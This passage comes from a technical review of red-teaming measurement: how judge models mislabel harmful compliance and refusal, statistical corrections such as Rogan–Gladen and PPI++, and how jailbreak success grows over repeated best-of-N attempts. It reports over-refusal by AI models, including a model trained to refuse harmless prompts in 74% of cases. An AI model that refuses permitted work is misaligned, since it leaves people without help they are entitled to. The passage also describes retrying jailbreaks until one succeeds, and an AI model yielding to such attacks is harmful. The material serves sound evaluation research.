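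Judges also agree less about harmful compliance than about refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had a second judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, label the responses that Llama-3.3-70B had labeled. The two judges' rates had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal and 0.356 for harmful compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, the judges put over-refusal at 8.61% and 8.71%, and harmful compliance at 0.11% and 1.12%. They disagreed most about partial disclaimers, indirect help and answers that opened with a safety warning.

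This adds uncertainty to the audit's main correlation that its confidence interval doesn't reflect. If one judge's harmful compliance rates correlate at −0.032 with over-refusal and at 0.356 with the second judge's rates, the second judge's correlation with over-refusal can be anything from −0.95 to 0.92. (For correlations a and b, the limits are ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)].) The 0.356 figure covers several prompt sets, so the limits for OR-Bench alone could differ, but a different judge could clearly change the result.

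One author also checked 50 XSTest responses on which the judges supposedly disagreed. The human label matched Llama-3.3-70B in 47 cases and Qwen-2.5-32B in 41. These counts can't be right if the judges disagreed on all 50 responses, because each human label could then match at most one judge, giving no more than 50 matches in total. The paper also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest. The check therefore provides little evidence about which judge is more accurate when they disagree.

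Agreement was better in SSP-Bench, at least on the order of the models. Scores from the main judge (gpt-oss-safeguard-120b) and Meta's Llama Guard 4 had a ρ of 0.968 across models, but their absolute values were far apart. The main judge rated GPT-4o 42.0% safe, while Llama Guard 4 rated it 92.6% safe.

Some of SSP-Bench's safety scores are inconsistent. GPT-4o scores 68.0% in the main results and 42.0% in the comparison of judges, although both figures come from the same judge. For Gemma-3-27B, the corresponding scores are 85.5% and 13.5%. With the scores from the judge comparison, the correlation between safety and over-refusal is about 0.78 across the 19 models that have both measures. The correlation is strong with either set of scores, but the absolute safety scores need more caution.

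### Changes during safety training

Training experiments can show how refusal and harmful compliance change as one model becomes stricter. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. After four passes through one set of refusal examples, the model's average rate of unsafe responses on three broader harm benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, while its refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

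Other training data improved discernment. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, one asking for persuasion or propaganda and the other for factual information. Adding harmless prompts of this kind to the training data reduced refusals of harmless prompts in a held-out test from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Under the threshold model, getting the same reduction on harmless prompts by raising the threshold, with discernment unchanged, would have cut refusals of harmful prompts to about 54%.

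López-Ávila and colleagues also correlated the unsafe rate with the refusal rate across successive checkpoints of each training run. This correlation describes how the rates change together during training, rather than how they differ between models. Both rates come from responses to the same harmful prompts, so part of any negative correlation results from how they are measured. The dependence is not exact, because Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe content and WildGuard labels refusals.

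Restricted range can also weaken correlations within a run. When the unsafe rate is near its floor, as it is at 0.14%, changes in the refusal rate may have no visible effect on it. The same problem occurs when the refusal rate is near its ceiling. Including the untrained model would add a point with far more unsafe responses and could make the correlation much stronger.

The runs had at most 12 passes through the data, with one checkpoint per pass. Each checkpoint inherits most of its behaviour from the one before, so 12 checkpoints provide less information than 12 separate models. More than 100 files of refusal scores were also missing for each of the three harm benchmarks, and the scoring program averages whichever benchmarks are available. The average refusal rate could therefore change from one checkpoint to the next because different benchmarks were included.

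### Predicting vulnerability from over-refusal

Al Hasan and Biswas interpret their correlation to mean that a model's refusal rate "provides essentially no information about its adversarial vulnerability". That claim is too strong, given the wide confidence interval. The OR-Bench results also suggest a nonlinear relationship, which Pearson's r can miss. Of the seven models with over-refusal rates above 7%, all but Airavata had harmful compliance rates below 2.5%. Of the other 14 models, eight had harmful compliance rates above 4%. The median rate was 0.3% in the first group and 6.6% in the second.

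This difference is only suggestive, because the cut-offs were not fixed in advance and chance could easily produce it in so few models (p ≈ 0.16 by Fisher's exact test). But one would expect this pattern if high over-refusal usually reflects strictness, while low over-refusal can reflect either permissiveness or good discernment. Over-refusal would then help predict harmful compliance mainly when it is high.

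The claim also applies only to refusal of harmless prompts. Refusing harmful prompts directly limits harmful compliance. Red-teaming runs usually record the refusal rate on harmful prompts, and the audit's result gives no reason to ignore it.

The audit also didn't measure vulnerability to an attacker who adapts. Its toxic prompts came from fixed benchmarks, and each model answered them once, with no prompts revised after a refusal. The robot study used direct instructions too. SSP-Bench comes somewhat closer, because 938 of its 1,768 harmful prompts are variants made with eight kinds of rewriting, but it doesn't adapt them to the model under test. A model could reliably refuse plain harmful requests and still comply with them in a role-play or a long conversation.

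Over-refusal would not be a safe substitute for measuring harm even if the two were strongly correlated. In Deniz and colleagues' results, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B refused only 0.4% and 1.3% of the harmless prompts, but their harmful compliance rates were 8.6% and 48.3%.

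## How judge errors distort success rates and correlations

A judge that misses some harmful responses and flags some harmless ones produces an ASR that differs from the true rate. Researchers who know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the ASR. Correlations are harder to correct, because they also depend on which responses the judge gets wrong.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of how often attacks would succeed under an ideal criterion, which the judge only approximates. In practice, human labels stand in for that criterion, so the "true" rate is the rate people would find by labelling every response. Correcting for judge error can't fix a bad criterion. If the criterion were that a response contains the word "hibiscus", an example from the same paper, even a perfectly corrected rate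 would be useless as a measure of safety.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Let θ be the true success rate. The judge's flags consist of the harmful responses it detects and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

observed ASR = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The invented judge from the first section had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. With θ = 20%, it flags 16% + 8% = 24% of responses. Collecting the terms that contain θ gives a simpler form:

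observed ASR = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate. The invented judge has a J of 0.7, so a rise of 10 percentage points in the true rate raises the observed rate by 7 points.

False alarms raise the observed ASR and missed harm lowers it. These errors cancel when the true ASR, θ, equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 33% for the invented judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect judge overstates rates below this point and understates rates above it.

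Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

estimated θ = (observed ASR + specificity − 1) / J

For the invented judge, (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.7 recovers the true 20%.

Kim and colleagues used this correction in their study of paper reviews, where a language model judged whether two criticisms were the same. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, so its false positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate is about 20%. The correction hardly changes an observed rate of 20%, but it reduces one of 5% to about 2%. The researchers published both raw and corrected rates, and their main conclusions held with either.

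### Precision scaling and four judges of the same responses

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared the HarmBench classifier and three prompted judges with human labels for 596 responses. Each response's reference label was the majority vote of three annotators.

Gao reports each judge's precision, sensitivity and accuracy, and how many harmful responses each prompted judge detected. Qwen2.5-7B detected 47 with a sensitivity of 0.174, which implies that about 270 responses (45%) were harmful. The figures for the other two prompted judges imply nearly the same total. All the counts and rates below are calculated from the published figures, and they reproduce Gao's accuracies to within 0.001.

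| Judge | Correct flags | False flags | Observed rate | Observed rate × precision | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 52.9% | 44.1% | 45.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36.2% | 29.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 8.4% | 7.9% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 45.3% |

Gao recommends that papers report ASR multiplied by the judge's precision. This removes false flags, but Gao acknowledges that it doesn't correct for missed harm. The result is the share of responses that are both harmful and flagged, or sensitivity × θ. The correction works for the HarmBench classifier, which missed only about 7 of the 270 harmful responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, which missed about 223, it lowers a rate that was already far too low. If the precision comes from the same run, the scaled ASR is best read as a lower limit on the true rate.

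Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, also scale ASRs by precision. They could not have used the Rogan–Gladen correction with their labels. People labelled only responses that an automatic judge had already scored as harmful, since labelling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. The sample therefore contains none of the harmful responses that the judge missed, so the judge's sensitivity, which the correction requires, can't be estimated.

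The identical values in the last column are no evidence that Rogan–Gladen works. The error rates come from the same 596 responses as the observed rates, so the formula has to return the share that people labelled harmful. A fairer test uses new responses. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 new responses are harmful and that each judge keeps the error rates it had in Gao's sample. The expected results are:

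| Judge | J | Observed rate | Observed rate × old precision | Rogan–Gladen, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.81 | 32.2% | 26.9% | 15% to 25% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.52 | 23.0% | 18.7% | 12% to 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 9% to 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.05 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0% to 42% |

Because harm is rarer in the new run, the classifier's precision would fall from 0.835 to about 0.60, so scaling by the old value leaves the ASR too high. The estimate for Phi-3.5-mini is close to 20% only because the remaining false flags and the missed harm nearly cancel. Rogan–Gladen estimates are centred on 20% for all four judges, but the interval for Qwen2.5-3B is too wide to be useful.

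### Why the interval widens

The Rogan–Gladen estimate has three sources of uncertainty: the observed ASR, the specificity and the sensitivity. The last two come from a calibration set, meaning responses that have both a human label and a judge label. If the calibration set has m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses, and the judge flags a share p of n new ones, then Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately:

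[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

The invented judge had 160 harmless and 40 harmful calibration responses. If it flags 24% of 1,000 new responses, the corrected ASR is 20%, with a 95% interval of ±7.4 percentage points. Treating the judge as perfect would give 24% ± 2.6 points, an interval that excludes the true value. Even an unlimited number of attacks would only narrow the corrected interval to ±6.4 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 human labels.

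The division by J² makes estimates of θ from weak judges very imprecise. When J is small, the observed rate barely changes as θ changes, so a small error in the observed rate becomes a large error in the estimate. With Qwen2.5-3B's J of 0.05, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of about 19 points in the estimate. At J = 0, the observed rate is the same for every value of θ, and the formula divides by zero.

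Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples by adding two imaginary labels, one correct and one incorrect, to each calibration group. Without this adjustment, if a judge made no mistakes on ten responses, its error rate would appear to be known exactly. In simulations with 200 calibration labels, their intervals contained the true rate, θ, about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values of θ.

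The estimate itself can fall below 0% or above 100%. If the hypothetical judge flags 8% of a run, less than its false-alarm rate of 10%, the formula gives −2.9%. Lee and colleagues cut off intervals at 0% and 100%.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, argues that the true rate cannot be inferred from a 0% judge rate without independent human labels. Even when the judge's sensitivity is known, the upper limit on the true rate can be loose. With no flags in 200 attempts, the usual limit of 1.5% rises to 7.5% for a judge that detects only a fifth of harmful responses.

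The same paper notes that the units in its Rogan–Gladen example don't match. Sensitivity was the share of failure patterns that the judge caught, whereas the observed rate was calculated over individual conversation turns. Similarly, in red-teaming, a sensitivity measured on single responses can't correct an ASR computed over tasks.

### Prediction-powered inference

Human labels can give a more precise ASR on their own than when they are used for a Rogan–Gladen correction. If the 200 labelled responses are a random sample from the run, they give an ASR of 20% ± 5.5 points without any judge. Lee and colleagues derive how good a judge must be for the corrected estimate to have less variance than the estimate from human labels alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, and unlimited unlabelled responses, J must be above about 0.78 when θ is 20% and above about 0.92 when θ is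 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was good enough.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the judge's rate on the unlabelled responses and subtracts its average error on the labelled ones. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimated θ = human rate on labelled responses + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled responses − judge's rate on labelled responses)

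If the judge flags more of the unlabelled responses than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample probably contained too little harm by chance, so the estimate goes up. The weight λ determines by how much. At λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI, and at λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The value that minimises the variance is:

λ = n/(n + m) × θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

Here m is the total number of labelled responses. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels instead of becoming unstable. For the invented judge with 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled responses, λ is about 0.51 and the interval is ±4.4 points, narrower than with either of the other methods.

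Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI++ with the best λ is asymptotically more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge with J above zero. They compared the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with 10% of each dataset as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals for a win rate, which can only lie between 0 and 1, averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen.

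This advantage depends on random sampling. Suppose the 200 labels come from an earlier run, in which the invented judge flagged 24%, and it flags 31% of a new run. If its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the true rate is now 30%, which is what Rogan–Gladen gives. PPI++ with the same λ gives only 23.6%, because it treats most of the increase as sampling noise. The assumptions are therefore different:

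- PPI++ needs the labelled responses to be a random sample of the responses under study. The judge's errors can follow any pattern.
- Rogan–Gladen allows the true rate to differ between the calibration set and the new run, but sensitivity and specificity must stay the same.

For a single red-teaming run, the first requirement is easier to guarantee because researchers can choose at random which responses to label. A sample restricted to flagged responses, like the one in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, doesn't meet that requirement.

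*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third method, which estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together and restricts the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. The restriction can introduce a small bias but reduces the variance. In estimates of how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses, the method reduced mean squared error by about 9% relative to existing methods. Letting the error rates also vary with the judge's confidence reduced mean squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

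### Attenuation of correlations over responses

If the judge's error rates depend only on whether a response is harmful, the effect on a correlation is simple. The judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones by exactly J, so the covariance of its flags with any other column is J times the covariance of the true labels with that column. The correlation shrinks by a slightly different factor, because the flags and the true labels also have different variances:

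observed r = true r × φ, where φ = J × √[θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))]

This φ is the phi coefficient between the judge's flags and the reference labels, and Shen and colleagues give φ². Statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation. For the invented judge at θ = 20%, the covariance falls to 70% of its true value and the correlation to 66%. When only 1% of responses are harmful, the same judge's errors reduce any correlation by more than three-quarters.

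Dividing the observed correlation by φ undoes the attenuation only if the judge's errors are unrelated to the other column. For the refusal flag this is unlikely, because a plain refusal gives a judge little to mistake for harm. Suppose that 50% of responses are refusals, 20% are harmful and 30% are neither. The true correlation between refusal and harm is −0.50. Two judges could both have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% and still distort it in opposite directions:

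| Where the judge's false flags fall | Observed correlation | Observed correlation ÷ φ |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often on refusals and other harmless responses | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| Only on non-refusals | −0.56 | −0.86 |

The second judge makes the correlation look stronger than it is, and the standard correction makes the estimate worse. Statisticians call this judge's errors differential because their rate depends on something other than harm. Here it depends on refusal, and it can also depend on the target model, the attack or the task.

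### Errors shared by refusal and harm judges

The refusal flag can be wrong too. If each judge's error rates depend only on the property it is labelling, then:

observed covariance = J for refusal × J for harm × true covariance + average error covariance

The error covariance is the share of responses that received both flags minus the product of the two flag rates, calculated over responses with the same true labels. It is zero if the judges make their mistakes independently. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) gives the equivalent formula for two judges that label the same property.

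When two judges make mistakes on the same responses, those mistakes can cancel the attenuation or even make the observed correlation stronger than the true one. Suppose 100 responses have the same mix as before, with 50 refusals, 20 harmful responses and 30 that are neither. If a refusal judge wrongly flags a fifth of the non-refusals, a harm judge misses a fifth of the harmful responses, and these mistakes are independent, the observed correlation is −0.36. If the four harmful responses that the harm judge misses are also the four that the refusal judge mistakes for refusals, perhaps because they open with an apology and then comply, the correlation is −0.53. Each judge's error rates are the same in both cases, so checking the judges separately would not reveal the difference.

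Studies of judges that perform the same task suggest that shared mistakes are common:

- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. Together the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.
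- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average φ of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced less than one.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between models that were individually more accurate.

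Judges of different kinds may still make correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found such correlations between language models and another type of grading model. This is only indirect evidence about refusal and harm judges, which answer different questions. A direct test would need human labels for both refusal and harm on the same responses.

### Correlations across target models

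Constant judge error distorts correlations much less when the rows are target models. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, each observed ASR is (1 − specificity) + J × θ. This is a linear rescaling of the true rates, so Pearson's r doesn't change as long as J is positive. The gaps between models shrink by the factor J, but their order stays the same.

Sampling noise weakens the correlation, and more so with a weak judge, which shrinks the real differences between models more than it shrinks the noise. Suppose the models' true ASRs have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 20%, each model faces 200 independent attempts, and true ASR correlates at 0.8 with another, error-free measure. The expected correlation between measured ASR and that measure is then about 0.70 with a perfect judge, 0.61 with the invented judge and 0.40 with Qwen2.5-7B. More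 attempts per model would bring all three closer to 0.8.

They would not help against differential error. Suppose two models both have a true ASR of 20%, and the judge detects 90% of the harmful responses from each. If it wrongly flags 5% of Model A's harmless responses and 20% of Model B's, the observed ASRs are:

- Model A: 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%
- Model B: 0.9 × 20% + 0.20 × 80% = 34%

False alarms account for the entire 12-point difference. Schwinn and colleagues found that judge error varies with the target model, the attack and the topic.

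Different refusal rates alone could produce this example. A judge might never flag a refusal but wrongly flag a quarter of harmless non-refusals. If Model A refuses 64% of attempts and Model B refuses 16%, the judge's false-alarm rate over all harmless responses is 5% for Model A and 20% for Model B. Across many such models, refusal rate and observed ASR would be negatively correlated even if every model produced the same amount of harm.

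The two-part analysis solves this version of the problem. The judge has the same error rates for both models among non-refusals, so Rogan–Gladen can correct the success rate within that group. The corrected rates are 55.6% for Model A and 23.8% for Model B. Multiplying each by the model's share of non-refusals (36% and 84%) gives an overall success rate of 20% for both. The method fails if the judge's errors on non-refusals also differ between models, for example because one model writes in a more alarming style.

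### Reusing one calibration set

Labelling a separate calibration set for every target model is expensive, so it is tempting to measure a judge's error rates once and use them for all models. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid for Rogan–Gladen if the error rates really are the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when they aren't. If Model A's ASR is corrected with Model B's error rates, the bias is:

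[θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J for Model B

Both differences are A minus B, and θ is Model A's true rate. In the example above, the bias is −(0.8 × 0.15) / 0.7, or about −17 points, so Model A's corrected ASR would be 2.9%, much further from the true 20% than the uncorrected 22%.

Errors in specificity matter most for well-defended models, because the formula multiplies them by 1 − θ, where θ is the true ASR. At a true ASR of 5%, a one-percentage-point difference in specificity causes 19 times as much bias as the same difference in sensitivity. Shen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their own method.

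Fiedler tested shared calibration on exam questions, where the judge decided whether a model's reasoning led to the correct answer. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of this difference were:

| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
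| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Using Qwen's error rates for both models worsened an estimate that already had the wrong sign, and the interval did not reveal the error. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence, but the resulting interval is uninformative because J was only 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++ gave the correct sign but overstated the difference, and its interval also missed the true value.

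Sharing labels doesn't avoid the problem for PPI++ either. Fiedler proves that PPI++ is unbiased with labels from another model only if λ is 1/J, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen. In the earlier example of two runs, setting λ to 1/J would change the PPI++ estimate from 23.6% to 0.20 + (0.31 − 0.24) / 0.7 = 30%.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the difference in J could be zero before sharing a calibration set, but passing this check isn't sufficient. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, yet shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0).

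These tests used exam answers, and it is less clear how well error rates transfer between red-teaming runs. Shen and colleagues leave transfer between tasks to future work. Even when one set of error rates is valid for all models, correcting with it does not change Pearson's r across models unless some estimates are cut off at 0% or 100%. This is because the correction applies the same linear formula to every model's ASR. Removing differential error requires labels from each model. At 200 labels per model, a study of 21 models would need 4,200 labels.

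## Attack success over repeated attempts

An attacker can retry after a refusal. When a study allows several attempts at each task, one flagged response makes the task count as a success. The resulting ASR can be far higher than the share of attempts that succeed. It depends on the number of attempts as well as the target model, and each extra attempt is another chance for the judge to make a mistake.

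### At least one success in N attempts

Let s be the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. If N attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − s)^N, so:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − s)^N

If refusals never count as successes, s is the share of attempts that are not refused multiplied by the success rate among those attempts. A target model that refuses 95% of attempts and gives harmful answers in half of the others has s = 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Despite the 95% refusal rate, its ASR over 100 attempts, the probability of at least one success, is 1 − 0.975^100, or about 92%.

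The next table compares three invented models. Half of each model's non-refusals succeed, and all tasks are equally difficult.

| Refusal rate | s | ASR, N = 1 | ASR, N = 10 | ASR, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 25% | 94% | 100% |
| 95% | 0.025 | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 99% | 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

The correlation between refusal rate and ASR is exactly −1 at N = 1, but −0.66 at N = 100. At N = 100, the first two models both have an ASR close to 100%, although one refuses almost twice as often as the other.

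### Variation between tasks

The formula describes a single task, and applying it to a benchmark's average s usually overstates the ASR. Suppose s is 0.25 for 10% of tasks and 0 for the rest. The average is again 0.025, but the ASR can't exceed 10% however many attempts the attacker makes.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that s varies between tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β). Their formula for the ASR over N attempts is equivalent to:

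ASR = 1 − [β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + N − 1) / (α + β + N − 1)]

Each factor is the average failure rate among tasks on which every earlier attempt has failed. The factors get closer to 1 because the easy tasks succeed early and leave the hard ones behind. The effect is large even when the average s stays at 0.025:

| Variation between tasks | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
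|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 22% | 92% | 100% |
| Moderate (α = 0.5, β = 19.5) | 2.5% | 19% | 60% | 86% |
| Strong (α = 0.1, β = 3.9) | 2.5% | 13% | 29% | 43% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in attacks on several models with 159 harmful prompts. Individual prompts followed the single-task formula, but the average ASR usually rose much more slowly because a few prompts had extremely low success probabilities. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt succeeded against it within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the average.

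Variation between tasks can also change which of two attacks has the higher ASR as N increases. If one attack always succeeds on 20% of tasks and never on the others, its ASR is 20% at every N. A second attack with s = 0.05 on every task starts at 5% but overtakes the first at the fifth attempt. Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal against GPT-4.1-mini, where the attack with the lower ASR at N = 1 had the higher ASR by N = 15.

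Their method predicts the ASR at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per task, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Such predictions depend on the distribution assumed for the hardest tasks, and a small run provides little information about those tasks. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) extended the range to 10,000 attempts per task on two models and found that a different distribution predicted the results better than the beta.

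### False positives accumulate

The same formula applies to a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, a task with no harmful responses still counts as a success with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With a false-positive rate of 1%, about 10% of such tasks count as successes at N = 10 and about 63% at N = 100.

Keeping that share below 5% at N = 100 would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or one mistake in 2,000 harmless responses. To show with 95% confidence that a judge is this accurate, people would have to label about 5,800 harmless responses and find that the judge flagged none of them. Correcting the ASR afterwards is also harder, because a specificity of 99% for single responses falls to 0.99^100, or 37%, for tasks with 100 harmless responses.

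Frequent refusals only partly protect against this. Suppose a target model refuses 95% of attempts and gives useless answers to the rest. If the judge recognises every refusal but wrongly flags one in five useless answers, its overall false-positive rate is 1%, and the model has an ASR of 63% at N = 100 even though it never gives harmful help.

Assuming independence is pessimistic because a judge may repeat the same mistake on the same tasks. If a tenth of the tasks each have a 10% false-flag rate and the rest have none, the overall rate is still 1%, but only about 10% of tasks have a false success at N = 100. Measuring f separately for each task would show whether the errors are concentrated in this way.

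Nguyen and colleagues found that their three judges diverged as attempts accumulated. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one response per request, all three judges gave an ASR of 0%. With 100 responses per request, the phrase list gave 100%, the trained classifier 80% and the prompted judge 50%. One author read the responses informally and put the true figure at about 42%. That reading had no written criterion, so it can't settle which judge is right, but it suggests that much of the increase under the phrase list was false. It also suggests that some of the increase was real, and that a single refusal is poor evidence that a model will keep refusing.

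Biroli's data come from 10,000 attempts at each of 400 tasks against Qwen2.5-3B, with Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier as judges. Biroli labelled 500 of the responses without seeing the judges' verdicts, and estimated that 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's were on harmful responses. Granite flagged at least one response for every task, while HarmBench flagged none for five tasks. For 39 tasks, the two judges never flagged the same response. The ASR was therefore 100% using Granite alone, 98.75% using HarmBench alone, and 90.25% if a success required both judges to flag the same response.

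HarmBench, the more precise judge, flagged about 11,200 responses. If 21% of those flags were wrong, there was an average of almost six false flags per task, so its high precision doesn't establish that nearly every task had a genuine success.

False flags matter most on the hardest tasks. If a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, 96% of its flags are correct when s is 0.25, 67% when s is 0.025, and only 7% when s is 0.001. Tasks that first count as successes after hundreds of attempts mostly have a low s, so the last part of the rise in ASR is the least trustworthy. On the 20 hardest tasks in Biroli's run, only 2 of 97 labelled responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all responses on those tasks, enough to give a task a 76% chance of a false success within 100 attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which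 popularised this kind of attack, notes that a classifier with fewer false positives would help establish how ASR grows at larger N.

### Stopping at the first flagged response

To save time, many systems stop working on a task once the judge flags a response. Stopping early doesn't change that judge's ASR, but it changes what others can learn from the recorded responses.

Suppose every task has s = 0.025, the judge again has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the limit is 100 attempts. The judge flags a response in 95% of tasks. If people read each flagged response, they will find a harmful one in only 64% of tasks, because about a third of the first flags are false. But if the system made all 100 attempts at every task, 92% of tasks would have a harmful response. False flags end some searches before a real success can occur, so having a second judge check the flagged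 responses removes false successes without recovering the real ones that would have followed.

Stopping at the first success also distorts averages over attempts. Suppose half the tasks have s = 0.25 and half have s = 0, with a perfect judge and a limit of 100 attempts. The average of s across tasks is 12.5%. An easy task ends after four attempts on average, with one success, while a hard task uses all 100, so about 1 in 104 recorded attempts succeeds, or 1%. If the target model refuses hard tasks more often, the refusal rate over recorded attempts will be too high, and a correlation between refusal and success will mainly describe the hard tasks.

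Making the same number of attempts at every task avoids both problems. If k of M stored responses are successes, the probability that a random selection of N contains at least one is:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N responses from M. With 2 successes in 100 responses, the probability that at least one of N = 10 randomly chosen responses succeeds is 19.1%. A researcher can calculate the whole curve of success probability against N from one set of responses, and recalculate it after scoring the same responses with a different judge.

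*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this calculation and notes that it describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differ from one another. Repetition doesn't help if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. As a check, the paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses per task divided by N. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments.

### Selecting responses by judge score

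Other systems make all N attempts and keep the response with the highest harm score. That score is weaker evidence of harm than the same score on a response chosen at random, because choosing the highest score favours responses that the judge has overrated.

If 100 equally harmful responses receive different scores only because of random, normally distributed judge error, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. With ten responses, it will be about 1.5 too high. When the responses do differ in harmfulness, choosing the highest-scoring one also favors more harmful responses, but its score still overstates how harmful it is. If real differences and judge error contribute equally to the variance in scores, half of the highest score's advantage over the average is error.

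The problem can be worse when the attacker revises its prompts in response to the scores. It may learn which kinds of wording the judge overrates, so even the average score can rise without any increase in harm. Scoring the final result with a separate judge would help if that judge doesn't make the same mistakes.

Chouldechova and colleagues compared the two approaches, using either the final judge or a separate scoring model to select the response. The separate scorer gave only a modestly lower ASR. Selection may do more damage than this difference suggests, because the scorer and the judge had the same kind of training, on different samples of the same data. They probably overrate many of the same responses, and the comparison would not reveal any error they share.

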